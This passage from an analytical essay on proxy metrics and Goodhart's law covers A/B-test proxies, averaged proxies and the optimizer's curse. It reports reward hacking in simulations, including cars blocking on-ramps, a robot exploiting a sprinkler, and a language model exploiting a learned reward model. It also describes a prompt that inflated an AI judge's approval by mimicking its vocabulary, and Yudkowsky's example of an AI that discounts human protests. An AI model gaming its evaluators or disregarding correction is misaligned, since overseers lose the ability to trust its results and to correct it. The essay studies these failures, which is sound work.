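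Let Y be the true effect of a launch on the north star metric. Neth's definitions then give the losses for each decision.

| Decision based on the proxy | True effect of launching | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Good (Y > 0) | 0 | −Y (a gain) |
| Launch | Bad (Y < 0) | −Y | −Y |
| Don't launch | Good (Y > 0) | Y | 0 |
| Don't launch | Bad (Y < 0) | 0 | 0 |

A bad launch adds to both losses, but a missed opportunity adds only to ideal loss.

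Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, looked for both kinds of mistake in tests of Netflix's personalization algorithms. Their proxy was a prediction of an outcome from users' first 14 days, and their stand-in for true utility was the average of that outcome over 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

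This is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so always predicting no clear effect would have been right that often. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which guarantees some agreement.

If Netflix launched every version that showed a significant improvement, 79% of the launches based on the proxy would also have passed on the 63-day data, and they would have included 65% of the versions that passed on that data. None would have had a significantly negative 63-day effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore found no clear case of positive actual loss, but the 35% of good versions that would not have been launched add to ideal loss. These percentages count versions, so they don't determine how large the ideal loss was. It may be smaller than 35% of the possible gains, because small improvements are easier to miss.

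Here the main drawback of the longer tests is the extra seven weeks they take. Zhang and colleagues argue that the wait is probably not worth it. A company that finds only 65% of the good versions needs about 53% more tests to gain as much, but shorter tests could let it run up to 300% more. The argument is based on the assumptions that the additional ideas would be as good as the present ones, that their effects add up, and that running another test costs little.

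Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, measured effect sizes instead of counts. Using 123 past tests at Netflix, they estimated the total effect on the north star metric of the changes a given rule would have launched. The rule's actual loss is the negative of this total. A rule that used a new proxy together with the old one would have gained about 33% more than the existing rule. The best possible decisions would have gained at least as much as the new rule so, if the estimate is right, the existing rule's ideal loss was at least about a third of what it gained. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance.

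Such totals are easy to overestimate. Suppose many new versions have no effect, but chance differences between users give them measured effects with a standard deviation of 1. If a company launches every version with a positive result, the launched versions have an average measured effect of 0.8 and an average true effect of zero. Running more tests of the same size doesn't reduce this overestimate.

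The same noise can make a bad proxy look good. Heavy users tend both to click more and to keep their subscriptions. If more of them happen to be assigned to the new version, clicks and retention both rise, even though the new version caused neither. A worthless proxy may therefore appear to work well in a study that uses the same users to pick the winner and to measure its benefit. Chou and colleagues avoided this by splitting the users in each test, using one part to choose a version and the other to measure its effect. One of their two new rules looked far better than the other before this correction, but the two were about equal after it.

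Even a company that can observe its north star metric may do better with a proxy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, analysed 15 Netflix tests with plays as the north star and clicks as the proxy. Clicks were about six times as sensitive to changes in the product. According to a statistical model fitted to these tests, choosing which changes to launch by their measured effect on clicks would raise plays more than choosing by their measured effect on plays, even with 25 million users in each group. A weighted average of the two metrics did best, with 52% of the weight on clicks for a typical group of 5 million users.

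The basic rule for choosing between using a proxy and paying to find true utility assumes that paying reveals true utility exactly. If paying gives only a noisy measurement, the company gains less than the ideal loss and can even do worse than it would with the proxy.

High agreement can also be an artefact of the tests. In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) reports that decisions based on the best proxies agreed with those of an "oracle" 98.4% of the time in 80 simulated tests. The oracle knew the effect on purchases and other conversions in 50 advertising tests, and on watch time and retention in 30 video recommendation tests. But launching was right in all 50 advertising tests and 29 of the video tests, and the best proxy favoured launching every time. A rule of always launching would have scored just as well. Amudala made the 50 advertising tests by dividing up a single trial, so they all tested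 the same treatment.

Amudala also calculated regret, which is meant to be the ideal loss per test. For the best proxy, it was zero in advertising and 0.002 in video. One bad proxy never led to a launch, so its actual loss was zero. Its regret in video appears as −0.115, although ideal loss can't be negative. The size is presumably right and the sign wrong, because using this proxy meant missing 29 good launches.

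Netflix's favourable results seem fairly typical of the industry. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The stand-in for true utility here is a long-run business outcome, such as the number of people still using the service months later. The experts largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, but the size of an effect is less stable. When Pinterest introduced notification badges, daily use rose by 7% at first, but the effect shrank to 2.5%.

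The exceptions mostly involve content quality, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and some pricing tests. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality terms, including penalties for clickbait, from its ranking formula. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. If Facebook had made the change for everyone because of the one-month results, it would have had a positive actual loss. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. If YouTube had decided based on the first three weeks, it would have kept the old ranking, with no actual loss but a positive ideal loss.

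The experts thought that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make more interesting reading. But few platforms have run enough long tests to learn how well their proxies work, so many reversals could go unnoticed.

None of this contradicts the theorem that optimizing a proxy drives every omitted feature to its lower bound, because an A/B test compares the status quo with one small change, not with the proxy optimum. A company could launch hundreds of versions that each look harmless but together reduce something that no test measures. Sigerson and colleagues set aside the combined effect of many changes.

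### Simulations that optimize further

In a simulation, researchers can define true utility and optimize the proxy as hard as they like. Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than a reference policy. If the reference policy is the status quo, this means that actual loss is positive. They also trained policies directly on the true reward wherever they could, which gives an estimate of ideal loss.

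The experiments covered five settings. In the traffic simulation, the reference policy is a model of human driving. In the pandemic simulation, a policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. In the diabetes simulation, a policy gives patients insulin, and the proxy puts saving money on insulin ahead of their health. In the fourth setting, a language model is optimized against a small model that predicts which answers people prefer, and a larger, more robust model stands in for true utility. In the last, a robot waters tomatoes but can also score by standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered.

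The rewards below are medians over five training runs, and the losses follow from them by subtraction. Each row has its own units.

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy optimized | Trained on true reward | Actual loss | Estimated ideal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 55.10 | 56.45 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 17.31 | 26.92 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 526.4 | 555.6 |
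| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | – | 7.21 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | 3.51 | 6.19 |

Actual loss is positive in every case. In traffic it is about 41 times the estimated attainable gain, because the automated cars learned to block the on-ramps. Cars already on the highway moved faster, while those on the ramps waited indefinitely. In the pandemic simulation, actual loss is 1.8 times the attainable gain. The reference policy in that simulation was far from the best, so comparing with it alone would miss more than a third of the ideal loss.

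Training on true reward doesn't always find the best policy. In the tomato experiment, it earned 8.54, but the best run that optimized the proxy while penalizing the robot for departing from the reference policy earned 9.17. Ideal loss is therefore at least 6.82, not 6.19.

The results show how large actual loss can be when a proxy fails, but not how often proxies fail. Although all five losses were positive, earlier researchers had used the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulations as examples of reward hacking, and the sprinkler gives the robot an obvious way to cheat. OpenAI had already reported in 2022 that, in tasks such as summarization, optimizing a learned model of human preferences eventually lowered the true objective.

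The sign of actual loss can also depend on the optimizer. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible outputs of a language model. The example is a calculation from chosen numbers, not an experiment.

| Output | Initial probability | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
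| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Wahi compares three methods of raising the proxy score. A flexible method, which represents training, can shift probability towards any output. Selection draws up to 4,096 outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Bounded conditioning, which represents rewriting a prompt, can shift probabilities only in one fixed pattern and up to a limit. The average true reward before optimization is 0.3085.

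| Method | Final true reward | Actual loss | Ideal loss (best output: 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible method | 0.398 | −0.09 | 0.50 |
| Selection | Near 0.100 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Bounded conditioning | 0.603 | −0.29 | 0.30 |

With the same proxy and starting point, two methods end in a gain and one in a loss. This difference reflects how far each method went, and the flexible method is not safer than selection. Wahi stopped the flexible method at an optimization strength of 20. By the paper's formula, it would fall below its starting point at a strength of just over 25, and pushed further, it too would approach 0.100. Selection still improves on the status quo when it chooses among 86 outputs, but not among 87.

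Bounded conditioning behaves differently because it can't reach the worst results under this proxy, though it can't reach the best ones either. The highest true reward within its limit is about 0.61, so its ideal loss is less than 0.01 if the feasible set contains only what this method can produce. A figure for ideal loss has no clear meaning unless the study reports which feasible set it used.

A limited method is not always safe either. Wahi's other proxy gives a score of 0.90 to output a, the most common and least valuable output. With this proxy, bounded conditioning ends with a true reward of 0.042, an actual loss of 0.27, because the proxy's worst mistake was on an output common enough for even a limited method to reach easily.

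Wahi also describes a working system in which a language model judged another system's answers. A change to the prompt raised the share of explanations that the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. Precision at finding defects, the independent measure, did not change. Actual loss was therefore zero by that measure, although someone watching only the approval rate would have reported a large improvement.

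### When the stand-in is itself a proxy

Precision at finding defects is not everything that matters about such a system either. Let v be the stand-in for true utility, and let e(s) = v(s) − u(s) be its error at state s. A study measures v(s₀) − v(s*). The equation that gave actual loss from the proxy's errors works for the stand-in's errors too, so the true actual loss is

ℓ₂ = [v(s₀) − v(s*)] + [e(s*) − e(s₀)].

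If the stand-in for true utility has the same error at the status quo and the proxy optimum, the error cancels. If it overestimates utility more at the proxy optimum, the measured loss is too small. This is likely when the stand-in omits some of the same features as the proxy.

Suppose the university department also cares about originality, z, which takes the same resources as papers and significance. True utility is x + y + z, the budget is still 20, and the department starts at (2, 2, 2). It maximizes papers and ends up at (4.17, 0, 0). An evaluator who knows that significance also matters, but doesn't think of originality, uses x + y to stand in for true utility. That measure rises from 4 to 4.17, while true utility falls from 6 to 4.17.

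The evaluator also gets ideal loss wrong. The state that scores highest on the stand-in has no originality and a measured value of 6.50, so the evaluator reports an ideal loss of 2.33. The state with the highest true utility has 2.74 of each feature and is worth 8.21, so the real ideal loss is 4.04.

The direction of the error is sometimes predictable. If the stand-in is correct about everything it includes, and true utility only adds the value of features that both the stand-in and the proxy omit, then the true actual loss is at least as large as the measured one. This is because those features are at their lower bounds at the proxy optimum, so they can't be worth more there than at the status quo. Under these assumptions, a study that measures a loss is right that there is one, but a measured gain may be false. If the stand-in omits something that the proxy improves, the study may instead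 report a loss where there was a gain.

This problem affects the studies to different degrees. Kusumastuti and John treat the original list of objectives as complete, but its creators may also have forgotten some. Netflix's 63-day outcome could miss changes that take a year to appear, and even a perfect measure of long-run use would not measure whether viewers benefited from watching. That gap matters much more if the true utility is the viewers' rather than the company's. In the traffic and tomato simulations, the true reward is correct by definition, so the losses are exact, but only for the simulated world.

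The clearest case is the language model, where Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on the larger reward model because they found that, with enough optimization, a policy could exploit its errors too. The larger model was good enough to detect that the smaller one had failed, but not to serve as an optimization target, so its highest possible score would not be an estimate of the best attainable utility. A further difficulty, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that even people's stated preferences can fail to capture what they care about.

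A second, independent measure helps, but the failures it can catch depend on what it is independent of. Wahi distinguishes new test cases from new evaluators. New cases can reveal that a system has memorized the old ones, but a trick that fools the original evaluator will still work if that evaluator also scores the new cases. A new evaluator may catch the trick, but if it scores only the old cases, it can miss failures that occur elsewhere. If both evaluators prefer long answers, their agreement is not evidence that long answers are better.

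## Deciding when true utility is uncertain

A department with no trustworthy measure of good research can still have beliefs about what good research might be. Suppose it lists the utility functions that could be the true one, u₁, …, uₘ, and gives them probabilities p₁, …, pₘ. Each function implies its own ideal loss and its own actual loss for the same proxy optimum, s*. Averaging over the functions gives the expected losses:

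- Expected ideal loss: E[ℓ₁] = Σ pᵢ max uᵢ(s) − Σ pᵢ uᵢ(s*), where each maximum runs over the feasible set S.
- Expected actual loss: E[ℓ₂] = Σ pᵢ uᵢ(s₀) − Σ pᵢ uᵢ(s*).

Apart from the maxima, everything here depends only on the average function, ū(s) = Σ pᵢ uᵢ(s). The department can also maximize this function as an averaged proxy, which is a proxy equal to the expected value of true utility given what the department knows.

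### Two results about averaged proxies

Optimizing an averaged proxy never has a positive expected actual loss if the status quo s₀ is feasible and the expectation is taken with the department's own probabilities. Let s̄ be the feasible state with the highest ū. The expected actual loss of moving there is ū(s₀) − ū(s̄), which is zero or less because s₀ is feasible too, so ū(s₀) can't exceed ū(s̄). The department may still lose utility if it is unlucky.

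The expected ideal loss of an averaged proxy equals the expected value of perfect information, which is the most utility worth giving up, before deciding, to learn the true utility function exactly. If the department learned that uᵢ was true, it would get max uᵢ, so its expected utility from being told the true function is Σ pᵢ max uᵢ. Without the information, the best it can expect is ū(s̄). The difference is the value of the information, which is also E[ℓ₁] when s* is s̄.

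A cruder proxy leads to some other state s*, and its expected ideal loss is

E[ℓ₁] = value of perfect information + [ū(s̄) − ū(s*)].

The bracketed term is never negative because no feasible state has a higher ū than s̄. The department can recover this part of the loss by switching to the averaged proxy, without measuring anything.

These results simplify the choice between keeping the status quo, using the proxy and paying for measurement. By the department's own probabilities, the status quo is never better than the averaged proxy, so the department only has to compare the measurement cost with the value of perfect information. Neth's condition for paying, c ≤ ℓ₁, is then correct if expected loss replaces known loss.

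### An example with two possible utilities

Suppose the department believes that only one of its two features matters, but doesn't know which. True utility is x, the number of papers, or y, their significance, with equal probability. A state is feasible, as before, if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20 and neither feature is below zero. (Neither function increases with both features, as the model requires, but the two results need only the maxima to exist.)

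| What the department does | Resulting state | Expected true utility | Expected ideal loss | Expected actual loss from (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes papers | (4.25, 0) | 2.12 | 2.12 | 0.88 |
| Maximizes the averaged proxy, (x + y)/2 | (3.32, 3.32) | 3.32 | 0.93 | −0.32 |
| Learns the true function first | (4.25, 0) or (0, 4.25) | 4.25 | 0 | −1.25 |

Someone who compares an inquiry with the paper count will think the inquiry is worth 2.12. But 1.20 of that comes from giving up a bad proxy, which the department can do without an inquiry, and the information is worth only 0.93 (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). If carrying out the inquiry reduces utility by 1.5, the department ends up with 2.75. That is better than the 2.12 from counting papers but worse than staying at (3, 3), and using the averaged proxy would be better still.

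Most inquiries can give wrong answers. Suppose a test is right 80% of the time about which feature matters. If the result is papers, the department becomes 80% sure that papers are what matters, and its averaged proxy becomes 0.8x + 0.2y. The best division of the 20 units is then also 80/20, with 16 for papers and 4 for significance, giving (4, 2). If the result is significance, the department chooses (2, 4). Its expected utility is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 in both cases, so the test is worth 0.28. Decision theorists call this the expected value of sample information.

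| Accuracy of the test | State if it favours papers | Expected true utility | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (3.32, 3.32) | 3.32 | 0 |
| 60% | (3.58, 3) | 3.35 | 0.03 |
| 80% | (4, 2) | 3.60 | 0.28 |
| 90% | (4.17, 1) | 3.85 | 0.53 |
| 100% | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 0.93 |

A test that is right with probability a has a value of 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a), for a up to 95%. This is the number of bits of information the test provides about which feature matters. Above 95%, the less likely feature is at its lower bound, so the department can't shift any more resources away from it.

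A weak test adds very little expected utility here. Raising the accuracy from 50% to 60% adds 0.03, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.40. These figures assume that the department knows how often the test is wrong. If it treats the 80% test as conclusive and puts everything into the favoured feature, its expected utility is only 3.40, and it loses most of the test's benefit. If it does the same with the 60% test, its expected utility is 2.55, which is worse than staying at (3, 3).

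All of this requires the candidate functions to share a scale. Craig Boutilier (2003), who studied how software should decide for users whose utility functions it doesn't know, pointed out that choosing by the average over possible functions depends on how each function is represented. If the department multiplies its second candidate by 3, that function still ranks every state as before, but the averaged proxy becomes (x + 3y)/2 and the department moves to (2.32, 3.91). To average the functions, the department has to judge how much a gain in significance would matter if significance is what counts, compared with how much a gain in papers would matter if papers are what count. It can't work this out from the preferences that each function represents.

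### When the probabilities are wrong

The guarantee about actual loss relies on the department's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose even odds are right, but the department is 80% sure that papers matter. It moves from (3, 3) to (4, 2), which is worth 3 on average at even odds, so it gets none of the 0.32 it could have gained. If it is 95% sure, the averaged proxy leads to (4.25, 0), the same state as the crude proxy. The department expects to gain 1.04, but at even odds its expected actual loss is 0.88.

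According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), maximizing expected utility also maximizes the total utility someone actually receives over many decisions, provided their predictions are calibrated. Roughly, predictions are calibrated if events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. The paper's exact condition is stricter, because calibration must hold separately for each set of cases with the same utility, but approximate calibration gives approximately the right total.

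An online service that launches hundreds of changes can check its calibration against later results, but a department that never finds out which utility function was true can't. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), the AI researcher Abram Demski argues that Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a prior (a set of initial probabilities) and updates it on evidence, doesn't guarantee calibration either, because the strong results about it usually assume that one of the hypotheses being considered is true. Even someone whose past estimates were calibrated has little evidence about the extreme states that optimization tends to reach. *AISC team report* (2023) notes that the best actions usually lead away from the cases where designers have plenty of data, so the decision depends heavily on the prior.

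### When the list leaves something out

If no function on the list depends on a feature, their average doesn't either, so maximizing the average drives that feature to its lower bound. Suppose originality, z, again draws on the same resources as papers and significance, and the department starts at (2, 2, 3). It still considers only x and y as possible utilities. Maximizing their average leads to (3.25, 3.25, 0), and the department expects to gain 1.25. But if x, y and z are equally likely to be the true utility, expected utility falls from 2.33 to 2.17.

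Including originality with too low a probability would have been much better than omitting it. If the department had given it a probability of 10% instead of a third, it would have gone to (3.17, 3.17, 1) and gained 0.11. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong generalizes this in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). He defends averaging over possible utility functions and finds that it works even with fairly inaccurate weights, but concedes that the problem remains if key variables are missing. Putting a variable in the wrong category can do as much damage as omitting it, for example by treating something essential as just another good to trade off.

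More information can also do harm when the list of candidate utilities is incomplete. Suppose true utility is (x + y)/2, so papers and significance both matter, but the department considers only x alone and y alone. Its averaged proxy happens to equal true utility and leads it to the best state, worth 3.32. It then commissions an inquiry, which convinces it that only papers matter, so it moves to (4.25, 0), worth 2.12. The department had expected the information to raise utility by 0.93, but acting on it lowered utility by 1.20, because uncertainty had led the department to give weight to both papers and significance.

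Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a more dramatic example. Programmers define human values by some relation to human brains and tell an AI to pursue whatever that definition means. While the AI knows little about brains, it is uncertain what the definition means, so it listens when people tell it that killing a cat is bad. Later it scans a brain, resolves the uncertainty, and learns that by the definition it should give people heroin. People's protests no longer count as evidence, because the AI already knows everything the definition refers to.

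Demski also worries that, even when the true function is on the list, maximizing an averaged proxy may sacrifice it completely if its probability is below one half, because a state that is terrible by one function can be good enough by the others. Suppose x + y can be at most 5, and the department is 51% sure that papers are what matters. It puts everything into papers, for an expected utility of 2.55. Moving there from (2.5, 2.5) gains 0.05 in expectation, with a 49% chance of losing 2.5. In Demski's version, an AI that gives equal probability to maximizing paperclips and maximizing staples has no reason to make some of each, so it makes only whichever takes fewer resources to make.

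Armstrong replied that this happens only if value is roughly linear in resources. If the true function falls steeply when some key variable runs low, the average falls too, and the optimizer has a reason to protect that variable. The department's original example supports this reply. The averaged proxy splits the budget evenly there because returns diminish, with each further unit of a feature taking twice the resources of the last, and averaging alone doesn't guarantee such hedging.

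A more cautious decision maker could maximize the lowest utility that any function on the list assigns, which gives (2.5, 2.5) in the linear example. Armstrong objects that this rule ignores probabilities. Suppose only one of a trillion trillion variables is essential, and nobody knows which. A decision maker following the rule would refuse to sacrifice any of them, whatever the gain, although each has a negligible chance of being the essential one. Armstrong argues that any good reason for caution can be included in the average, for instance as a steep penalty on certain losses. This works for the reasons the decision maker thinks of, but someone may want a cautious rule because they don't trust themselves to have included them all.

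### The optimizer's curse

When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. This is called the optimizer's curse. Andrew Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) recounts that the term seems to come from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. In their illustration, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker is disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage in Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

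Disappointment can occur without loss. All the options in that illustration are worth zero, so both proxy losses are zero whichever one the decision maker picks. Loss arises when some options are worse than others and have noisier estimates. In an example from Arbital, five actions are worth $10 each, with errors of about $2, and five are worth −$20 each, with errors of about $100. If the errors are normally distributed, one of the bad actions has the highest estimate about 90% of the time, so the expected ideal loss is about $27.

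Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. Suppose the prior for every action is a normal distribution with a mean of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15. An estimate of $100 with an error of $100 is weak evidence, so the revised estimate is about −$3. An estimate of $12 with an error of $2 hardly changes. The decision maker now chooses a good action unless a bad one has an estimate of around $750 or more. The revised estimates are an averaged proxy and, if the prior is right, choosing the highest one causes no disappointment on average.

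A commenter on Muehlhauser's post objected that the remedy only produces new estimates with the same problem. They have it only to the extent that the prior is wrong, but a wrong prior can still lead to a bad choice. If the prior has a standard deviation of $100 instead of $15, the estimate of $100 shrinks only to $47.50, and the bad action ranks first again. Arbital's article adds that the more possibilities someone searches, the more likely they are to find one where the prior, or the assumed size of the errors, is badly mistaken.

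In some cases the proxy is still the best guide. If true utility and the proxy follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, and the decision maker can observe only the proxy, the option with the highest proxy score also has the highest expected utility. With a correlation of 0.5, an option 4 standard deviations above average on the proxy is, on average, 2 standard deviations above average in utility. A decision maker who takes the score at face value therefore overestimates the option's utility, but still makes the best choice available.

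*When is Goodhart catastrophic* treats a proxy as the sum of true utility and an error. If the two are independent, optimizing the proxy may achieve nothing, but it can't push expected utility below zero, the average outcome. Expected utility can fall below zero only if error and utility are connected, for example because they compete for the same resources. Someone whose status quo is well above average can still have a positive actual loss from independent errors, because optimizing the proxy may return them to the average.

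### Does it help to know that proxies fail?

In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong asks what an agent gains from knowing only that Goodhart's law is true. True utility is u = û + W, where û is the proxy and W is its error. If the agent considers every W exactly as likely as −W, the average W is zero and the average of u is û. The agent therefore maximizes the original proxy, as if it were certain the proxy was correct.

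Armstrong finds this symmetry unreasonable. Suppose a factory wants nails, and the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. Reversing the sign of W gives a different candidate for true utility: twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. Nobody wants that, yet the symmetric agent treats it as just as likely as wanting nails. People who invoke Goodhart's law usually mean that maximizing the proxy leaves things worse than some default, which is to say that actual loss is positive. In symbols,

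W(s₀) − W(s*) > û(s*) − û(s₀).

The right-hand side is how much the proxy rises, which can't be negative. So if some W satisfies the condition, −W doesn't, and the agent must rule out at least half of its probability. The average of what remains is generally not zero, so the agent no longer maximizes û alone. The condition is also stricter for more capable agents, because they can raise the proxy further.

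The first reply to the post was that an agent may learn very little about other policies from a fact about one. For example, the status quo is worth 0, and two other states have proxy scores of 2 and 1.9. Each score is off by 3 and is equally likely to be too high or too low. The agent then learns that the state scoring 2 is worse than the status quo, so that state must be worth −1. If the two errors are independent, the state scoring 1.9 still has an expected value of 1.9. The agent chooses it, and half the time gets −1.1. If both scores have the same error, the agent learns that the second state is worth −1.1 and keeps the status quo.

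Armstrong conceded that a single bit of information can't help much. The commenter suggested assuming that every policy with too high a proxy score is worse than the default, though this might just be a complicated way to tell the agent to settle for a good enough score. This assumption is probably closer to what people mean by Goodhart's law, since those who believe in it expect more than just the top state to be bad. But the agent still needs to know how high a score is too high.

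Another reply used a linear example in which optimizing the proxy helps until the spare resources run out and then does harm. Someone who knew that all the functions were linear, and that the proxy omitted exactly one feature, still wouldn't know whether to start optimizing the proxy, because that depends on how valuable the omitted feature is and whether any resources are spare. The same commenter asked how an agent that knows only the proxy could assign probabilities to W. It can do so only if its designers supply some knowledge of true utility that isn't in the proxy.

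In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong returned to the symmetry. If U is the proxy and V is the true goal, then 2U − V is another possible goal. Wherever the proxy overestimates V, it underestimates 2U − V by the same amount, so the mathematics alone doesn't explain why proxies should fail in the harmful direction. A commenter objected that it is cheating to choose a second goal that is correlated with the proxy, because people use a proxy when they can't measure their true goal well. Competition for resources and the optimizer's curse are also reasons to expect harmful errors, since both make the proxy overestimate the true goal in the states that maximize the proxy.

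### Does the payment rule require knowing the answer already?

The payment rule compares the measurement cost with the ideal loss, which is defined by true utility. So it may seem that the department has to know true utility before it can decide whether to pay to learn it.

The two-function example shows that this doesn't follow. Whichever function is true, the averaged proxy gives the department a true utility of 3.32, and the most it could have achieved is 4.25. The department therefore knows that its ideal loss is 0.93 without knowing which function is true. It should accept an inquiry that would lower its utility by 0.5 and reject one that would lower it by 1.

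The ideal loss will usually differ between the candidate functions, so the department needs its expected value. This requires probabilities, but rough ones are often enough. Perfect information is never worth more than 0.93, whatever probability the department gives to papers, so it can reject the inquiry that costs 1 without estimating that probability. The inquiry that costs 0.5 is worthwhile for any probability between about 14% and 86%. The department can also use bounds on the ideal loss. A cost above the highest possible loss rules out paying, and a cost below the lowest possible loss makes paying better than using the proxy. The department needs to consider its probabilities more carefully only if the cost falls between these bounds.

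Some of the regress remains. To value a fallible inquiry, the department has to know how often inquiries of that kind are right. Checking a panel's accuracy requires cases where someone already knows how good the research was, and if such cases were easy to find, the department would have little need for the panel. Agreement with other panels doesn't show that a panel is accurate, because they may all make the same mistakes.

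Working out the probabilities and the averaged proxy also takes time, so the department has to decide how much effort to put into deciding. It could commission a preliminary study of whether to hold the inquiry, and before that a study of whether to commission the preliminary one. Given the department's probabilities, no such study can be worth more than 0.93, the value of perfect information. This limits how much effort is justified, but the department still has to stop calculating at some point and rely on judgement.

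The limit also holds only for the functions on the list. If the department has never considered originality, its estimate of 0.93 omits whatever it would gain by discovering that originality matters. The department can assign some probability to "something else", but it can't work out the best state for a function it hasn't described. This is the part of the objection that can't be answered with bounds and prior expectations.

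### Neth's dilemma

Neth raises a more radical problem: people must choose which utility function to maximize before they can apply decision theory. A broad function, sensitive to everything that matters, is a plausible measure of value, but nobody can write it down and use it. A narrow function, such as one that depends only on money, is easy to use but subject to proxy failure. Neth compares this with a dispute from the 1940s. Nelson Goodman objected that Rudolf Carnap's formal logic of induction gave sensible results only with the right choice of basic predicates, and Carnap agreed that choosing them needed a further theory. In the same way, decision theory can't be applied until someone discovers the correct utility function.

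One possible solution is to start from preferences. If someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as preferring a to c whenever they prefer a to b and b to c, then a theorem guarantees that they act as if they were maximizing some utility function, even if they never write it down. Neth replies that this gives very little guidance, because the axioms don't restrict what the function rewards. A department that always prefers more papers, whatever their quality, satisfies them. Learning someone's preferences in enough detail is also no easier than learning their utility function, since the two tasks are equivalent under suitable assumptions.

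If Neth is right that true utility often can't be learned at any price, paying to learn it is no longer an option, but the department can still compare the proxy with the status quo. That comparison involves only two states, and the department can sometimes make it confidently even when it couldn't describe the best state. The value of perfect information is also still an upper limit on the value of a partial inquiry, even though nobody can provide perfect information.

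The department can also use an averaged proxy, which doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dilemma because it can be sensitive to every feature that anyone thinks might matter without requiring anyone to know the true function. Demski objects that a mixture of slightly wrong functions is also slightly wrong, so hard enough optimization should make it fail too. This is a good reason to distrust the list and the probabilities, but it doesn't refute the guarantee, which already allows for every error that the department considers possible.

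Neth concludes that decision procedures based on maximizing a function are often self-defeating in the long run, and applies this to effective altruism and cost-benefit analysis, whose metrics are best understood as proxies. The conclusion is plausible for a charity evaluator who maximizes one measure of cost-effectiveness and ignores everything else. It is less secure for one who averages over all the things that might matter and compares the result with doing nothing. A critic who claims that this second evaluator will do harm has to argue that the probabilities are wrong or that the evaluator has left out something that matters. Both faults are common, but they are faults in particular estimates, and evaluators can look for them.

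Marklund and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy that contains too little information about the true reward would do better to follow an uninformed policy. Here too, if that policy is feasible, an agent with an averaged proxy and accurate probabilities would never expect less than the uninformed policy offers, because it could always choose that policy itself. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, an agent with even a modest amount of information can beat present performance if its capabilities are sufficiently limited. They call this Goldilocks' law. An imperfect proxy can therefore be worth using even when nobody could ever specify true utility, as long as the optimizer isn't powerful enough to reach the states where the proxy is badly wrong.

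## Stopping early or revising the proxy

The department doesn't have to carry on until it reaches the proxy optimum. Neth defines both losses there, but the same subtractions work at any state sₜ on the way:

- Ideal loss at sₜ: ℓ₁(t) = max u(s) − u(sₜ).
- Actual loss at sₜ: ℓ₂(t) = u(s₀) − u(sₜ).

The two losses still differ by the attainable gain, so they rise and fall together. Both are smallest at whichever state on the path has the highest true utility.

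The table assumes that the department first puts its spare resources into papers and then gives up significance for still more papers.

| Start | State reached | True utility | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 4 | 2.64 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | (4, 2) | 6 | 0.64 | −2 |
| (2, 2) | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |
| (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 6 | 0.64 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 | 0.06 | −0.58 |
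| (3, 3) | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |

If the department starts at (3, 3), optimizing the count to the end produces a loss of 1.75, but stopping in time would produce a gain of 0.58. From (2, 2), the department gets 76% of the attainable gain if it stops at (4, 2), but only 9% if it continues to the end. A department that starts with few papers and a lot of significance can do even better by stopping early. From (1, 4), it moves to (2, 4) and then along its budget limit. Ideal loss falls to zero at (3.32, 3.32), the best feasible state, and then rises to 2.40 if the department continues.

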